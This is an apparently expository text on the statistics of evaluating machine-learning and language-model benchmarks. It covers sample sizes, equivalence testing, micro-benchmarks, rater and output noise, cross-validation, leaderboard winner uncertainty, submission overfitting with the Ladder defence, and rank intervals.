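The next table uses Wang's rule to show how many test items are needed for 80% power. The middle column assumes a fixed gap of one percentage point. The last column assumes that the better system makes 10% fewer errors, which is a gap of 5 points at 50% accuracy but 0.2 points at 98%.

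| Accuracy | Gap of 1 point | 10% fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19,600 | 785 |
| 80% | 12,600 | 3,140 |
| 90% | 7,060 | 7,060 |
| 98% | 1,540 | 38,500 |

A one-point gap is easier to detect near the top of the scale, but it is also a much bigger achievement, since a system at 98% has to remove half of its remaining errors to gain a point. If each new system removes a constant share of the errors, the number of items needed roughly doubles each time the error rate halves. Systems that are more alike than Wang's rule assumes need fewer items, but there is a limit to how alike they can be. On the PolyRoute messages, for example, even two copies of the best fine-tuned model, trained from different random starting points, disagreed on 2.7% of the items.

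Researchers in handwriting recognition faced this problem in the 1990s, when error rates were already low. Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998), in *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?*, calculated that for an error rate of about 1%, a test needs at least 10,000 independent characters. If E is the best system's observed error rate, the true rate is then at most 1.25E with 95% confidence, and a difference of 0.3E between two systems is significant. In *Design of experiments for the NIPS 2003 variable selection benchmark*, Guyon states the result as a rule of thumb:

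n = 100 / error rate

In other words, the test set should be large enough for a system to make about 100 errors. The random variation in a count of 100 is about 10, so the standard error is 10% of the error rate E. If two systems' errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference between their error rates is about 0.14E. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 0.28E, close to the 0.3E in the paper. The rule ensures that an observed difference of 0.3E is significant, but it doesn't ensure 80% power, because a true difference of that size would produce a significant result in only slightly more than half of all tests.

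Guyon and colleagues suggest collecting the 10,000 characters by taking 100 from each of 100 writers. Errors on the same writer's characters may not be fully independent, and a correlation of just 0.01 between them would double the variance of the estimated error rate.

The organizers of a 2003 contest in selecting useful input variables applied the rule to one of their tasks, telling handwritten fours from nines. According to the slides *Results of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, an expected error rate of 3.5% gave 2,857 test examples, and the organizers used 6,500. Guyon, Gunn and colleagues describe the scoring in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*. They compared every pair of entries with a McNemar test at the 5% level and gave each entry 1 point for a significant win, −1 for a significant loss and 0 if the difference was not significant. When it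 was not significant, they preferred the entry that used fewer variables.

The PolyRoute benchmark has far fewer test messages than the 1998 rule requires. Its best fine-tuned system made only 11 errors, and the rule would require about 2,900 messages for a system that accurate.

### Showing that two systems are equally good

To show that two systems are about equally good, testers need an equivalence test, because a non-significant difference is not evidence of equivalence. The tester first declares a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The standard method then uses two one-sided tests to reject the possibilities that system A is worse than system B by more than the margin and that it is better by more than the margin. With each test at the 5% level, both reject when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus and plus the margin.

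In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) applies the method to claims about compression. Developers often store a model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run, and report that its quality has hardly changed. Singh examined 16 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None had a margin declared in advance or came with the item-level results a reader would need to check the claim.

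Singh also compared item-level results for 1,707 combinations of a compressed model and a test. In 145 cases, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these the two models disagreed on individual items. In the most extreme case, a test with 198 questions, compression turned 34 correct answers into wrong ones and 34 wrong answers into correct ones. The 90% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about −7 to +7 points, so the identical scores would not establish even that the models' accuracies are within 5 points of each other.

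The number of items an equivalence test needs depends on the margin and the discordance rate, which is how often the two systems disagree. For a margin of 2 points, Singh calculates 749 items for GPQA, a set of science questions, and 2,164 for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPQA needs fewer items, although it is harder, because compressed models typically disagreed with their originals on 4.8% of its questions, compared with 14.0% on MMLU. Testers therefore cannot judge how many items they need from a test's difficulty.

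These numbers are too low for the 80% power that Singh intended. If the true difference is zero, chance can push the observed difference past either end of the margin, so each end can cause failure in only 10% of tests. The correct factor is (1.645 + 1.28)², or 8.56. Singh uses 0.84 in place of 1.28, which gives a factor of 6.18 and a power of 60%. Reaching 80% takes about 1.39 times as many items, or roughly 1,040 for GPQA and 3,000 for MMLU. The standard version of GPQA has only 448 questions. With the correction, certifying equivalence within a margin takes more items than detecting a difference of the same size, which is the opposite of what Singh says.

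As Singh notes, the calculation assumes that the two models are exactly equal. If they actually differ by half the margin, the test needs almost three times as many items. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. Most of the comparisons in Singh's collection were too small to show either equivalence or a difference. Among the more recent compressed models, 17% of the comparisons established equivalence within 2 points, 6% showed a significant difference, and 78% did neither.

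### Can a few well-chosen items replace a large test?

The sample-size formula assumes that items are chosen at random, but some items are more informative than others. If every model gets two questions either both right or both wrong, the second adds nothing to a comparison. Several research groups have used this idea to build micro-benchmarks, small sets of items meant to reproduce a full benchmark's results.

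Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, compared four ways of choosing a small subset of a benchmark's items with random selection. For three of their four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, they used published results from 470 language models. In each of 50 trials, they usually chose the items using results from 300 randomly selected models and checked how the subset ranked models outside that group. They looked for the smallest accuracy gap between two models on the full benchmark at which the subset ranked them in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time.

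With 10 questions, the best method was Anchor Points, which groups questions on which models' confidence rises and falls together and takes the central question from each group. It could rank two models if they were at least 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, or 6 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. With the other methods, the minimum gap on BIG-Bench Hard was almost 15 points. With 10 random questions from the original MMLU, it was 20 points.

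Choosing questions deliberately rather than at random helps less as the number of questions grows. With 500 random MMLU-Pro questions, models 2 points apart were ranked correctly more than 90% of the time. Scaling that result down with the standard-error formula, and allowing for ties, gives a minimum gap for reliable ranking of about 5 points with 50 random questions and just over 3 points with 100. Anchor Points could order models 3.5 points apart with 10 questions, so it has a clear advantage at 50. Yauney and colleagues found that it was still better than random selection at 100. With about 250 questions or more, random selection was competitive, and every method could order models 2 points apart.

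With 1,000 questions, Anchor Points had become the least reliable method. Almost half of its groups contained a single question. The largest tenth contained half of all the questions, so each question chosen from a large group had to represent many others.

Micro-benchmarks are least useful for comparing similar models. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to tell two models apart, but 51% of the pairs were closer than that. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods needed a gap of 2 points, and 21% of the pairs were closer than that.

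This study uses the same standard as Zhan and colleagues, an 80% chance of ranking two systems in the right order, which is more lenient than an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between them. The choice of items also depends on results from many other models on the full benchmark, and a new kind of model may not follow the same patterns.

### Smoother metrics and noisier subjects

Another way to use fewer test examples is to get more information from each one. Right-or-wrong scoring gives two systems the same mark when both fail an example, even if one came much closer. A smoother metric can use the probability that a language model assigned to the correct answer. For example, bits-per-byte is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower values are better, and two models rarely tie.

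Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested this at the Allen Institute for AI in *Signal and Noise*. Developers often train small models on several candidate datasets, then use the best dataset to train a large model. The researchers measured how often two models with 150 million parameters ranked in the same order as two models with 1 billion parameters trained on the same datasets. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the orders matched 51% of the time with exact-answer scoring, which is about chance, and 90% with bits-per-byte. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, the rate rose from 68% to 95%. The average over 30 tests rose less, from 77% to 84%, because accuracy already worked fairly well on many of the easier tests.

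They also found that removing parts of a benchmark can improve its predictions. For each subject in MMLU, they divided the spread of scores between models (the signal) by the fluctuation in one model's score over the last steps of its training (the noise). Scores on the 16 subjects with the highest ratios predicted the order of the larger models 2.6 percentage points more often than scores on the full benchmark did. Poor answer keys may explain part of this. An earlier review of MMLU had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 subjects, and 10 of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

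Heineman and colleagues measured noise from training, so their ratios cannot replace Var(d) in the sample-size formula. Some tests, such as the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, have little sampling noise, but their scores fluctuate strongly during training. Both methods also change what the test measures. A ranking on 16 subjects may differ from the true ranking on all of them, and a model that assigns a high probability to the reference answer may not produce a correct answer itself.

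## Which uncertainty remains however many examples are added?

Adding test items averages out only what varies from item to item. An influence shared by all items, such as the luck of one training run or the choice of one subject, stays in the score however many items are added. Inconsistent ratings cause random variation in scores that shrinks as items are added, but they also raise every system's RMSE by an amount that more items do not remove.

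| Source | Effect of more test items | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Shrinks | Score both systems on the same items |
| Label noise, random variation | Shrinks | Collect several ratings per item |
| Label noise, floor on RMSE | No change | Average several ratings, or subtract the noise |
| Output noise | Shrinks | Run each item several times |
| Luck in training | No change | Train several times |
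| Choice of subject | No change | Test on more subjects |

### Inconsistent raters set a floor on RMSE

In the film-trailer experiment described in *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017), participants watched ten trailers in each round, but only five counted. The other five made it harder to remember earlier ratings. The paper reports that 35% of users rated consistently, about 50% used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more.

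These percentages must describe person-trailer pairs, not people. About 90% of participants changed their rating of the least consistent trailer at least once, so at most about 10% can have been consistent on all five trailers. Of the 335 pairs, 213 had varying ratings, leaving 36% with constant ones.

As before, let a person's ratings of a film have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let Δ be the distance from μ to the system's prediction. The rater's deviations from μ average zero, so the average squared error is σ² + Δ², and

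RMSE ≈ √[ mean of (σ² + Δ²) ]

The best possible system predicts every mean exactly, so Δ is always zero. Its RMSE is √(mean of σ²), which researchers on recommender systems call the magic barrier. The number of ratings does not appear in this expression, so adding more ratings does not lower the barrier.

Jasberg and Sizov put the floor in their experiment at about 0.733 stars, but they counted only the 213 pairs with varying ratings. Including the constant pairs lowers it to 0.58. They also estimated each variance by dividing by five instead of four, which makes the estimate 20% too low on average. Correcting both gives about 0.65.

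For the Netflix Prize, they assumed that customers were as inconsistent as the trailer raters and estimated an RMSE floor of 0.6687. The winner's RMSE of 0.8567 could then still fall by 22%. This estimate depends heavily on how researchers measure inconsistency. When Jasberg and Sizov asked the same participants how confident they were in each possible star rating, the typical uncertainty was 1.3 stars. Netflix customers cannot have been that inconsistent on average, because the winning system's RMSE was far below 1.3.

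The floor does not change the order of two systems' true RMSEs on the same items, but it makes the gap between them look smaller. If 0.6687 is right, the winner's predictions were typically 0.54 stars from the customers' mean ratings and Cinematch's were 0.68 stars away, an improvement of 21%. The RMSE improved by only 10%.

Jasberg and Sizov write that the square root makes this bias hard to subtract, but testers can easily subtract it before taking the root, because the MSE is the mean of σ² plus the mean of Δ². Two independent ratings per item are enough to estimate the mean of σ², which equals half the average squared difference between them. Testers can also use the average of K ratings as the reference value, which divides the floor by √K.

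### Does the "significant RMSE" measure the same thing?

Jasberg and Sizov's significant RMSE is meant to ignore errors that a rater's own inconsistency could explain. It counts only ratings outside an interval around the prediction that contains 95% of the distribution of the rater's possible ratings. The interval widens as the prediction gets worse, so 5% of the possible ratings count for every system.

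The metric is therefore the RMSE of each rater's largest possible errors. It does not remove the floor either, because for normally distributed ratings even a perfect prediction has a significant RMSE of 2.36σ, compared with an ordinary RMSE of σ.

The two metrics can also rank systems differently. Suppose half the raters are consistent (σ = 0.3) and half are erratic (σ = 1.0).

| | Distance from mean, consistent raters | Distance from mean, erratic raters | RMSE | Significant RMSE |
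|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.02 | 2.03 |
| System B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 2.17 |

B ranks higher by RMSE, but A ranks higher by significant RMSE. Significant RMSE penalizes a miss more when the rater is erratic, which is the opposite of its purpose. Subtracting the noise from the MSE serves that purpose better and uses every rating.

### How many ratings does each item need?

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) studied this question with simulated ratings fitted to real datasets. One dataset has 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. In the simulation, one model answered as the human raters would and the other made additional errors. The main metric was the absolute difference between a model's average answer and the raters' average on each item, averaged over items.

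With 1,000 items, the better model's lead was significant only with at least 25 ratings per item. For a fixed total number of ratings, fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each could work better than more items with fewer ratings each. The best split depended on the metric, and more items with fewer ratings worked better when the score was the share of items on which one model came closer to the raters.

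*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rankings were more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two on each of n/2. This seems to contradict the advice to collect many ratings per item.

The choice of metric can explain the difference. If a system's score is a plain average of ratings, extra ratings on the same items reduce only the error from rating noise, while extra items also reduce the error from variation between items. For a fixed number of ratings, it is therefore best to collect one per item.

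When a metric takes the absolute difference between two averages, collecting more responses per item can help more than adding items, because noise in the averages hides small errors. Let s be the standard deviation of that noise. If a model is off by a much smaller amount δ, its mean absolute error is only about 0.4δ²/s higher than that of an exact model. Four times as many responses per item halve s, which doubles this gap and halves the spread of the per-item differences between the two models. The gap, measured in standard errors, is then four times as large, whereas four times as many items would only double it.

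This calculation assumes that the models also give more answers per item, as they did in the simulation. If each model made one fixed prediction, extra ratings and extra items would help about equally when the noise is large. Part of the apparent benefit of more raters therefore comes from running the models more often, which is usually cheaper than hiring people.

Homan and colleagues treat every rating as independent. In practice, the same person often rates many items, so an unusually strict rater affects all of those ratings. Adding items for the same few people to rate does not average out their habits. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for this and finds that tests need more raters. In separate comparisons, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, one of its datasets, and from 9 to 20 on toxicity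 ratings.

*Forest vs Tree*, a related study of categorical ratings, also examines how to divide a budget between items and raters. According to the news site The Decoder, it found that about 1,000 ratings, rather than 25,000, can be enough if testers divide them well. Majority-vote scores need many items with few raters each, while measuring the full range of opinion needs fewer items with more raters per item.

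### Running the same items again

Output noise arises because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Let p be a model's probability of answering a particular item correctly. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result then has two parts:

total variance = variance of p across items + average of p(1 − p)

The first is the data part, which exists because some items are harder than others. The second is the output part. More items reduce the effect of both, but running each item K times reduces only the output part:

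SE² = (data part + output part / K) / n

Miller gives an example in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data part is then 1/12 and the output part is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Two runs per item cut the total by a third, and four cut it in half, to 1/8. More runs can cut it by at most two thirds, to 1/12, because the data part shrinks only with more items.

Averaging helps more when testers compare two models on the same items. The shared difficulty of the items cancels, which reduces the data part of the variance, but the two models' random outputs are independent, so their output parts add up. In the simple statistical model behind Wang's rule, where both models have the same chance of success on each item, random outputs account for half the variance of one model's score and all the variance of the difference between the two scores.

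Real pairs of models come fairly close to this. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the output part, so it accounted for less than a fifth of the variance. For two training variants of one model on SWE-bench Verified, the data part was about a sixth of the output part. Averaging 36 runs would then cut the standard error to about a quarter of its single-run value. On HumanEval, a paired comparison needs an 8-point lead for significance, and averaging lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

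Rerunning helps much less when measuring a single model's score. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two prompts. They estimated that unlimited runs would narrow the median model's confidence interval by 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so there was little output noise to remove.

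They also warn against treating one model's 495 runs on 99 problems as 495 independent items. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for estimating performance on those 99 problems alone.

The choice between more runs and more problems also depends on cost. If new problems were free, one run per problem would always be best. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, on this benchmark, repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and that five runs per problem are optimal when it costs about 88 times as much.

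Miller advises against lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's outputs are, as a shortcut to reducing the output part. In his true-or-false example, p is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At zero temperature, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each p becomes either 0 or 1. The output part disappears, but the data part triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce the total. Wang saw a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of understanding code. The output part was larger than the data part at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

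Some developers report only the spread between runs. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on Arabic-centric language models, gives the standard deviation over three runs, which is below one point for almost 90% of the results but averages 3.1 points on a test with 100 questions. These standard deviations measure only output noise. At 50% accuracy, the full standard error of one run on 100 questions is 5 points, so a spread of 3.1 points would account for only 38% of the variance.

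Three runs also give a poor estimate of the output noise. Wang recommends calculating the variance for each question and then averaging. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times smaller than that of an estimate based only on the five overall scores.

Enough runs can make even a trivial difference statistically significant. Wang describes two models, one with a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and the other with a 61% chance. Averaging over enough runs shows that the second is better, but if each model answered every question many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100%.

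### Training again on different data

Chance variation in training can affect every answer a system gives, so adding test examples does not average it out. A researcher who claims that one training method is better than another cannot ignore this variation, but someone choosing between two finished systems can, because those are the systems they will use.

Researchers often train the same design several times on one training set and average the scores on one test set. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) point out in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* that this does not reduce the error from the choice of test items. They recommend cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly split the data at random into training and test sets, train a new system each time and average the results.

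They express the benefit as a "sample gain", the number of times larger a single test set would have to be to give equally precise scores. For K splits, the gain is approximately

K / [1 + (K − 1)ω]

Here ω is the share of the data in each test set multiplied by the correlation between two trained versions' errors on the same items. If each test set contains a fifth of the data and all versions make the same errors, ω is 0.2 and the gain cannot exceed 5. The gain can exceed 5 if the versions make different errors, because reusing an item then provides some new information about the training method.

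In simulations with 200 splits, the sample gain was 4.8 for ridge regression (a simple linear method), about 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a method that uses random features. On real medical images and customer reviews, it reached about 11 after 20 splits. These figures cover only the noise from the test items, although repeated splitting also averages over chance variation in training. Some uncertainty always remains because every split reuses the same finite dataset.

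One of their experiments shows that a larger test set can fail to correct a ranking. They trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict star ratings from 3,000 Yelp reviews. XLM-RoBERTa won most individual comparisons, but it occasionally failed to learn the task, so BERT was slightly better on average. Over 50 repetitions, BERT ranked first 24% of the time with a single split, at most 18% with a larger test set, and 56% when they averaged 20 splits.

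Cross-validation requires access to the training procedure and enough computing power to repeat it, so it cannot improve a leaderboard where developers submit only the answers of their finished systems.

### A thousand more questions on the same subject

A system may be much better at some subjects than at others. Suppose a model's true accuracy averages 50% across the subjects in a field, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between subjects. If the test covers S randomly chosen subjects with m questions each, the variance of its score, in squared percentage points, is

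100/S + 2,400/(S × m)

The first term comes from the choice of subjects and the second from the choice of questions within them.

| Subjects | Questions per subject | Total questions | Standard error for the whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.8 points |

A second thousand questions on one subject hardly change the standard error of a model's estimated accuracy across the field. They measure its accuracy on that subject more precisely, but give almost no information about how far its accuracy on the next subject will differ. A thousand questions on one subject estimate accuracy across the field about as precisely as 24 questions from 24 different subjects, and no number of questions on one subject could estimate it more precisely than 25 questions from 25 different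 subjects.

The same applies to one system's lead over another if the size of the lead varies between subjects. Testers can include this variation in a rank interval by resampling whole subjects, but not if the test covers only one subject. A hospital that needs a system only for radiology does not need to account for variation between subjects. For that hospital, increasing the test from 1,000 to 2,000 radiology questions would reduce the standard error from about 1.6 points to 1.1.

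## How certain is first place when many systems compete?

First place on a long leaderboard is less certain than a win between two systems with the same score gap, because any of the weaker systems may outscore the best one by luck. The leader's score also tends to be too high, since a system is more likely to come first when the test items happen to suit it.

A leaderboard with k systems has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, or 190 pairs for 20 systems. If all 20 are equally good, a significance test at the 5% level will still show a difference in about 5% of the pairs, so a reader who tests every pair can expect nine or ten false differences.

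### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose 20 systems all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors on a test of 500 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.79 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the center, so the leader would score about 83.3%, which is 3.3 points too high. Its expected score on a new test would still be 80%.

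The excess is smaller if the systems tend to succeed and fail on the same items, because luck that they share does not affect who comes first. If every pair of systems has the same discordance rate, the expected excess for 20 systems is

1.87 × √(discordance rate / 2n)

If two systems are each 80% accurate and make errors independently, their discordance rate is 32%. The table compares this with 16%, the rate Wang's rule gives for typical pairs of language models, and 7.2%, the rate for the two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified.

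| Equally good systems | Pairs | Excess of top score, independent errors | Excess, 16% discordance | Excess, 7.2% discordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 points | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 10 | 2.1 points | 1.5 points | 1.0 points |
| 20 | 190 | 3.3 points | 2.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 4,950 | 4.5 points | 3.2 points | 2.1 points |

Comparing two systems chosen after seeing the scores is no safer when the systems' errors are correlated. With 20 equally good systems and independent errors, first and last place are on average 6.7 points apart, or 2.6 standard errors of the difference. The gap between them would be significant in an ordinary test at the 5% level in about 92% of such contests. Correlated errors shrink the gap and its standard error by the same factor, so this percentage stays the same.

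A system that really is better can also miss first place when it has many rivals. Suppose one system has a true accuracy of 82% and the other 19 have 80%, again with independent errors. The better system would outscore any given rival about 79% of the time, but it would finish ahead of all 19 only about 26% of the time.

### How often would another benchmark have a different winner?

*STRABLE* gives an upper limit on how often two independent benchmarks of the same size would put different systems first:

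P(different winners) ≤ 2(k − 1) × Φ( −Δ₁√N / (σ√2) )

Here Δ₁ is the true gap between the best system and the runner-up, N is the number of datasets in each benchmark, and σ is the standard deviation of a system's score from one dataset to the next. The same argument works for test items, with N as the number of items.

The derivation adds up the ways the two benchmarks could disagree. They can have different winners only if the wrong system comes first on at least one of them, which explains the factor of 2. For the wrong system to come first, at least one of the k − 1 rivals must outscore the best system. The runner-up is the most likely to do so, and the probability that it does is the Φ term, the misordering formula for two independent scores.

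For two systems, the limit is 5% when the true gap is 1.96 standard errors of the difference. For 20 systems, the gap has to be 3.01 standard errors, which takes about 2.4 times as many datasets if the true gap stays the same. For the 445 pipelines that *STRABLE* evaluated, it takes about 3.9 times as many. Halving the gap takes four times as many, so the number of datasets needed depends more on the size of the gap than on the number of systems.

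The limit is loose because it treats every rival as being as close to the leader as the runner-up is. With 20 systems and a gap of one standard error, the limit is 6.0, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Identifying a stable winner can take fewer datasets than establishing a stable full ranking, because the first depends on the gap between the top two systems and the second on the smallest gap anywhere in the list. If the leader is 2 points ahead and two systems in the middle are 0.5 points apart, identifying the winner takes only about a sixteenth as many datasets. If the top two systems are the closest pair, as in the Netflix Prize, it takes about as many datasets as the full ranking.

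A lower-ranked system can be more likely than the runner-up to displace the leader. *STRABLE* gives an example in which the runner-up trails the leader by 0.05 and a weaker system trails by 0.20, but the weaker system's gap varies five times as much between datasets. Measured in standard errors, the weaker system is then closer to the leader than the runner-up is. Results also varied widely between datasets in *STRABLE*'s own data. When systems were ranked separately on the third of tables with the fewest words per cell and the third with the most, the two rankings disagreed on about 45% of the pairs of systems. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 50%.

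### What happens when teams submit again and again?

Contestants can usually submit many versions of a system and see the score of each. If they keep every change that raises the score, they will also keep some changes that help only on those test items. Their score is then too high for the same reason that the leader's score is, even if only one team takes part.

Feedback can do more damage than simply choosing the best of many attempts. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on a test with yes-or-no answers that requires no knowledge of the task:

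1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept sets contain.

Each kept set of random labels is right slightly more often than chance on the scored items, and the majority vote adds these small advantages together. Blum and Hardt simulated a leaderboard that used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. By a rough calculation, 500 random submissions would bring the majority vote to about 58% on those 4,000 labels, while choosing the best of the 500 would give only about 52.4%. On the other 8,000 labels, the majority vote is right about half the time.

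Competitions usually defend against this by hiding part of the test set, as the Netflix Prize did. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, calls the visible part public and the hidden part private. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on data about the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, with nearly 2,000 participants. The public leader had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it fell to eighth on the private data. In a bootstrap analysis, first place was solid, but second and third could have changed places.

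A private set protects the final ranking from tuning, but the winner can still be lucky on the private items. Pavão, in *How to judge a competition* (2023), notes that contest rules often say chance plays no role, although the prize may go to a team whose score does not differ significantly from its rivals'.

The private set also has to be large enough. *MS MARCO* (2021) tested entries to a search-engine benchmark on 45 private queries as well as the 5,793 public ones. The system that led on the public queries placed third or fourth on average across bootstrap samples of the private ones, depending on the metric. This drop is only weak evidence of overfitting (fitting the public queries better than new ones), because standard errors are about 11 times as large on 45 queries as on 5,793 if the queries in both sets are equally variable.

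Even a private test set does not stay safe if organizers keep reporting scores on it. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard, the Ladder, that gives contestants less information about the noise. It stores each team's best score. When the team submits again, the Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the old one by more than a fixed margin, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

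Most submissions therefore tell the team only that it has not made a clear improvement. With a margin of 1 point, a score can improve at most about 100 times between 0% and 100%, however many versions the team submits. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the displayed best score is at most proportional to

(log(mn) / n)^(1/3)

for m submissions and n test items. Under their attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows at least in proportion to √(m/n), which rises much faster with the number of submissions. The proof is of little practical use for a small test, though. With 4,000 items and 500 submissions, it only limits the error to something over 20 points. In the simulated attack the Ladder did much better than that, and its error was no larger than one would expect from the luckiest of the random submissions.

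Another version of the Ladder needs no fixed margin. It compares each submission with the team's previous best on the same items and shows the new score if the improvement is larger than one paired standard error. This is a lenient test, with a significance level of roughly 15%.

Blum and Hardt tried this version on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality. It changed only a few places in the top ten of either leaderboard, partly because the contest had little overfitting to correct. They also used the private data to compare the leading public entry with each of the next nine. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that the leader differed significantly only from the entries in eighth and ninth place.

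*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder has a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the test sample is small.

### How much overfitting did real contests have?

Contestants seem to overfit the public test set much less than a deliberate attack could. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found little or no sign of substantial overfitting, even in contests with up to 35,000 submissions. Possible overfitting was somewhat larger among the entries with the best public scores, but still typically below 1 percentage point of accuracy.

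In most of the 34 contests that used accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within 2 points, and it was about as often positive as negative. Five contests had larger differences. One had not split its data at random, one had recordings from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private set of about 200 items or fewer. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

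*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) gives a gloomier impression, with charts in which public and private scores diverge. But half of those charts show the contests with the largest average differences, so they don't show what happens in a typical contest.

Blum and Hardt suggest a reason why repeated use of a test set often does little harm. Developers who change course only after a clear improvement ignore small fluctuations, so they are in effect using the Ladder.

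The results are less reassuring about first place than about the general level of the scores. An effect of half a point makes little difference to an estimate of the top systems' accuracy, but it can be larger than the gaps between them. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to measure overfitting by changes in rank, because noise alone can reshuffle a large group of similar entries.

### Turning pairwise tests into a range of ranks

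A rank interval gives the places that the data leave open for a system. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, use a method that the statistician Sture Holm proposed in 2013. For a 95% interval, it works as follows:

1. Compare every pair of systems on the same items with two one-sided paired t-tests, one for each direction.
2. For each system, collect the k − 1 p-values for the claim that a rival is better, and apply Holm's correction at a level of 2.5%.
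3. Do the same for the claim that a rival is worse.
4. The system's best possible rank is one plus the number of rivals shown to be better. Its worst possible rank is k minus the number shown to be worse.

The correction is necessary because each system is involved in many tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Holm's version sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with the level divided by the number of tests, the next with the level divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It finds at least as many differences as Bonferroni's and is valid even when the tests are correlated.

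Take a made-up leaderboard with six systems. The table shows system C's five rivals.

| Rival | p-value for "rival is better than C" | p-value for "rival is worse than C" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| B | 0.020 | 0.980 |
| D | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| E | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| F | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Holm's limits for five tests are 0.005, 0.00625, 0.0083, 0.0125 and 0.025. In the middle column, A's p-value is below the first limit, but B's p-value of 0.020 is above the second, so only A counts as better than C. In the last column, the p-values for F and E are below their limits and D's is not, so only F and E count as worse than C. C's rank interval therefore runs from 2 to 4. B would also have counted as better than C in a single comparison at the 2.5% level.

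With 20 systems, the strictest limit is 2.5% divided by 19, which requires a lead of 3.01 standard errors. The *STRABLE* bound has the same threshold, because both calculations divide 5% by 38. On a 500-item test with a discordance rate of 16%, the required lead is about 5.4 points.

Neuhof and Benjamini tested the intervals on simulated leaderboards. If two systems are tied for second place, each has the true ranks 2 and 3, and its interval has to include both. With ties, bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks only 66% of the time, while intervals from the method above covered them 98% of the time. Without ties, coverage was 98% for the bootstrap and 99.9% for the method above.

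The bootstrap handles ties poorly because it resamples around the observed scores, which already include each system's luck. If 20 systems are equally good, every rank interval should run from 1 to 20. But a system that happened to come third will rarely come last in a resample, so its interval will be too short. The paired method, by contrast, has higher coverage than necessary, so some of its intervals are wider than they need to be.

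### The interval for whichever system came first

A 95% rank interval of this kind is valid for a system that the reader chose in advance, such as a developer's own model. The same guarantee does not apply to the system in first place, because the reader chose it for its result. A valid interval for that system requires intervals that are correct for all systems at once. Neuhof and Benjamini achieve this by applying Holm's correction to all k(k − 1) one-sided tests together. With 20 systems there are 380 tests, and the strictest limit rises from 3.01 to about 3.65 standard errors.

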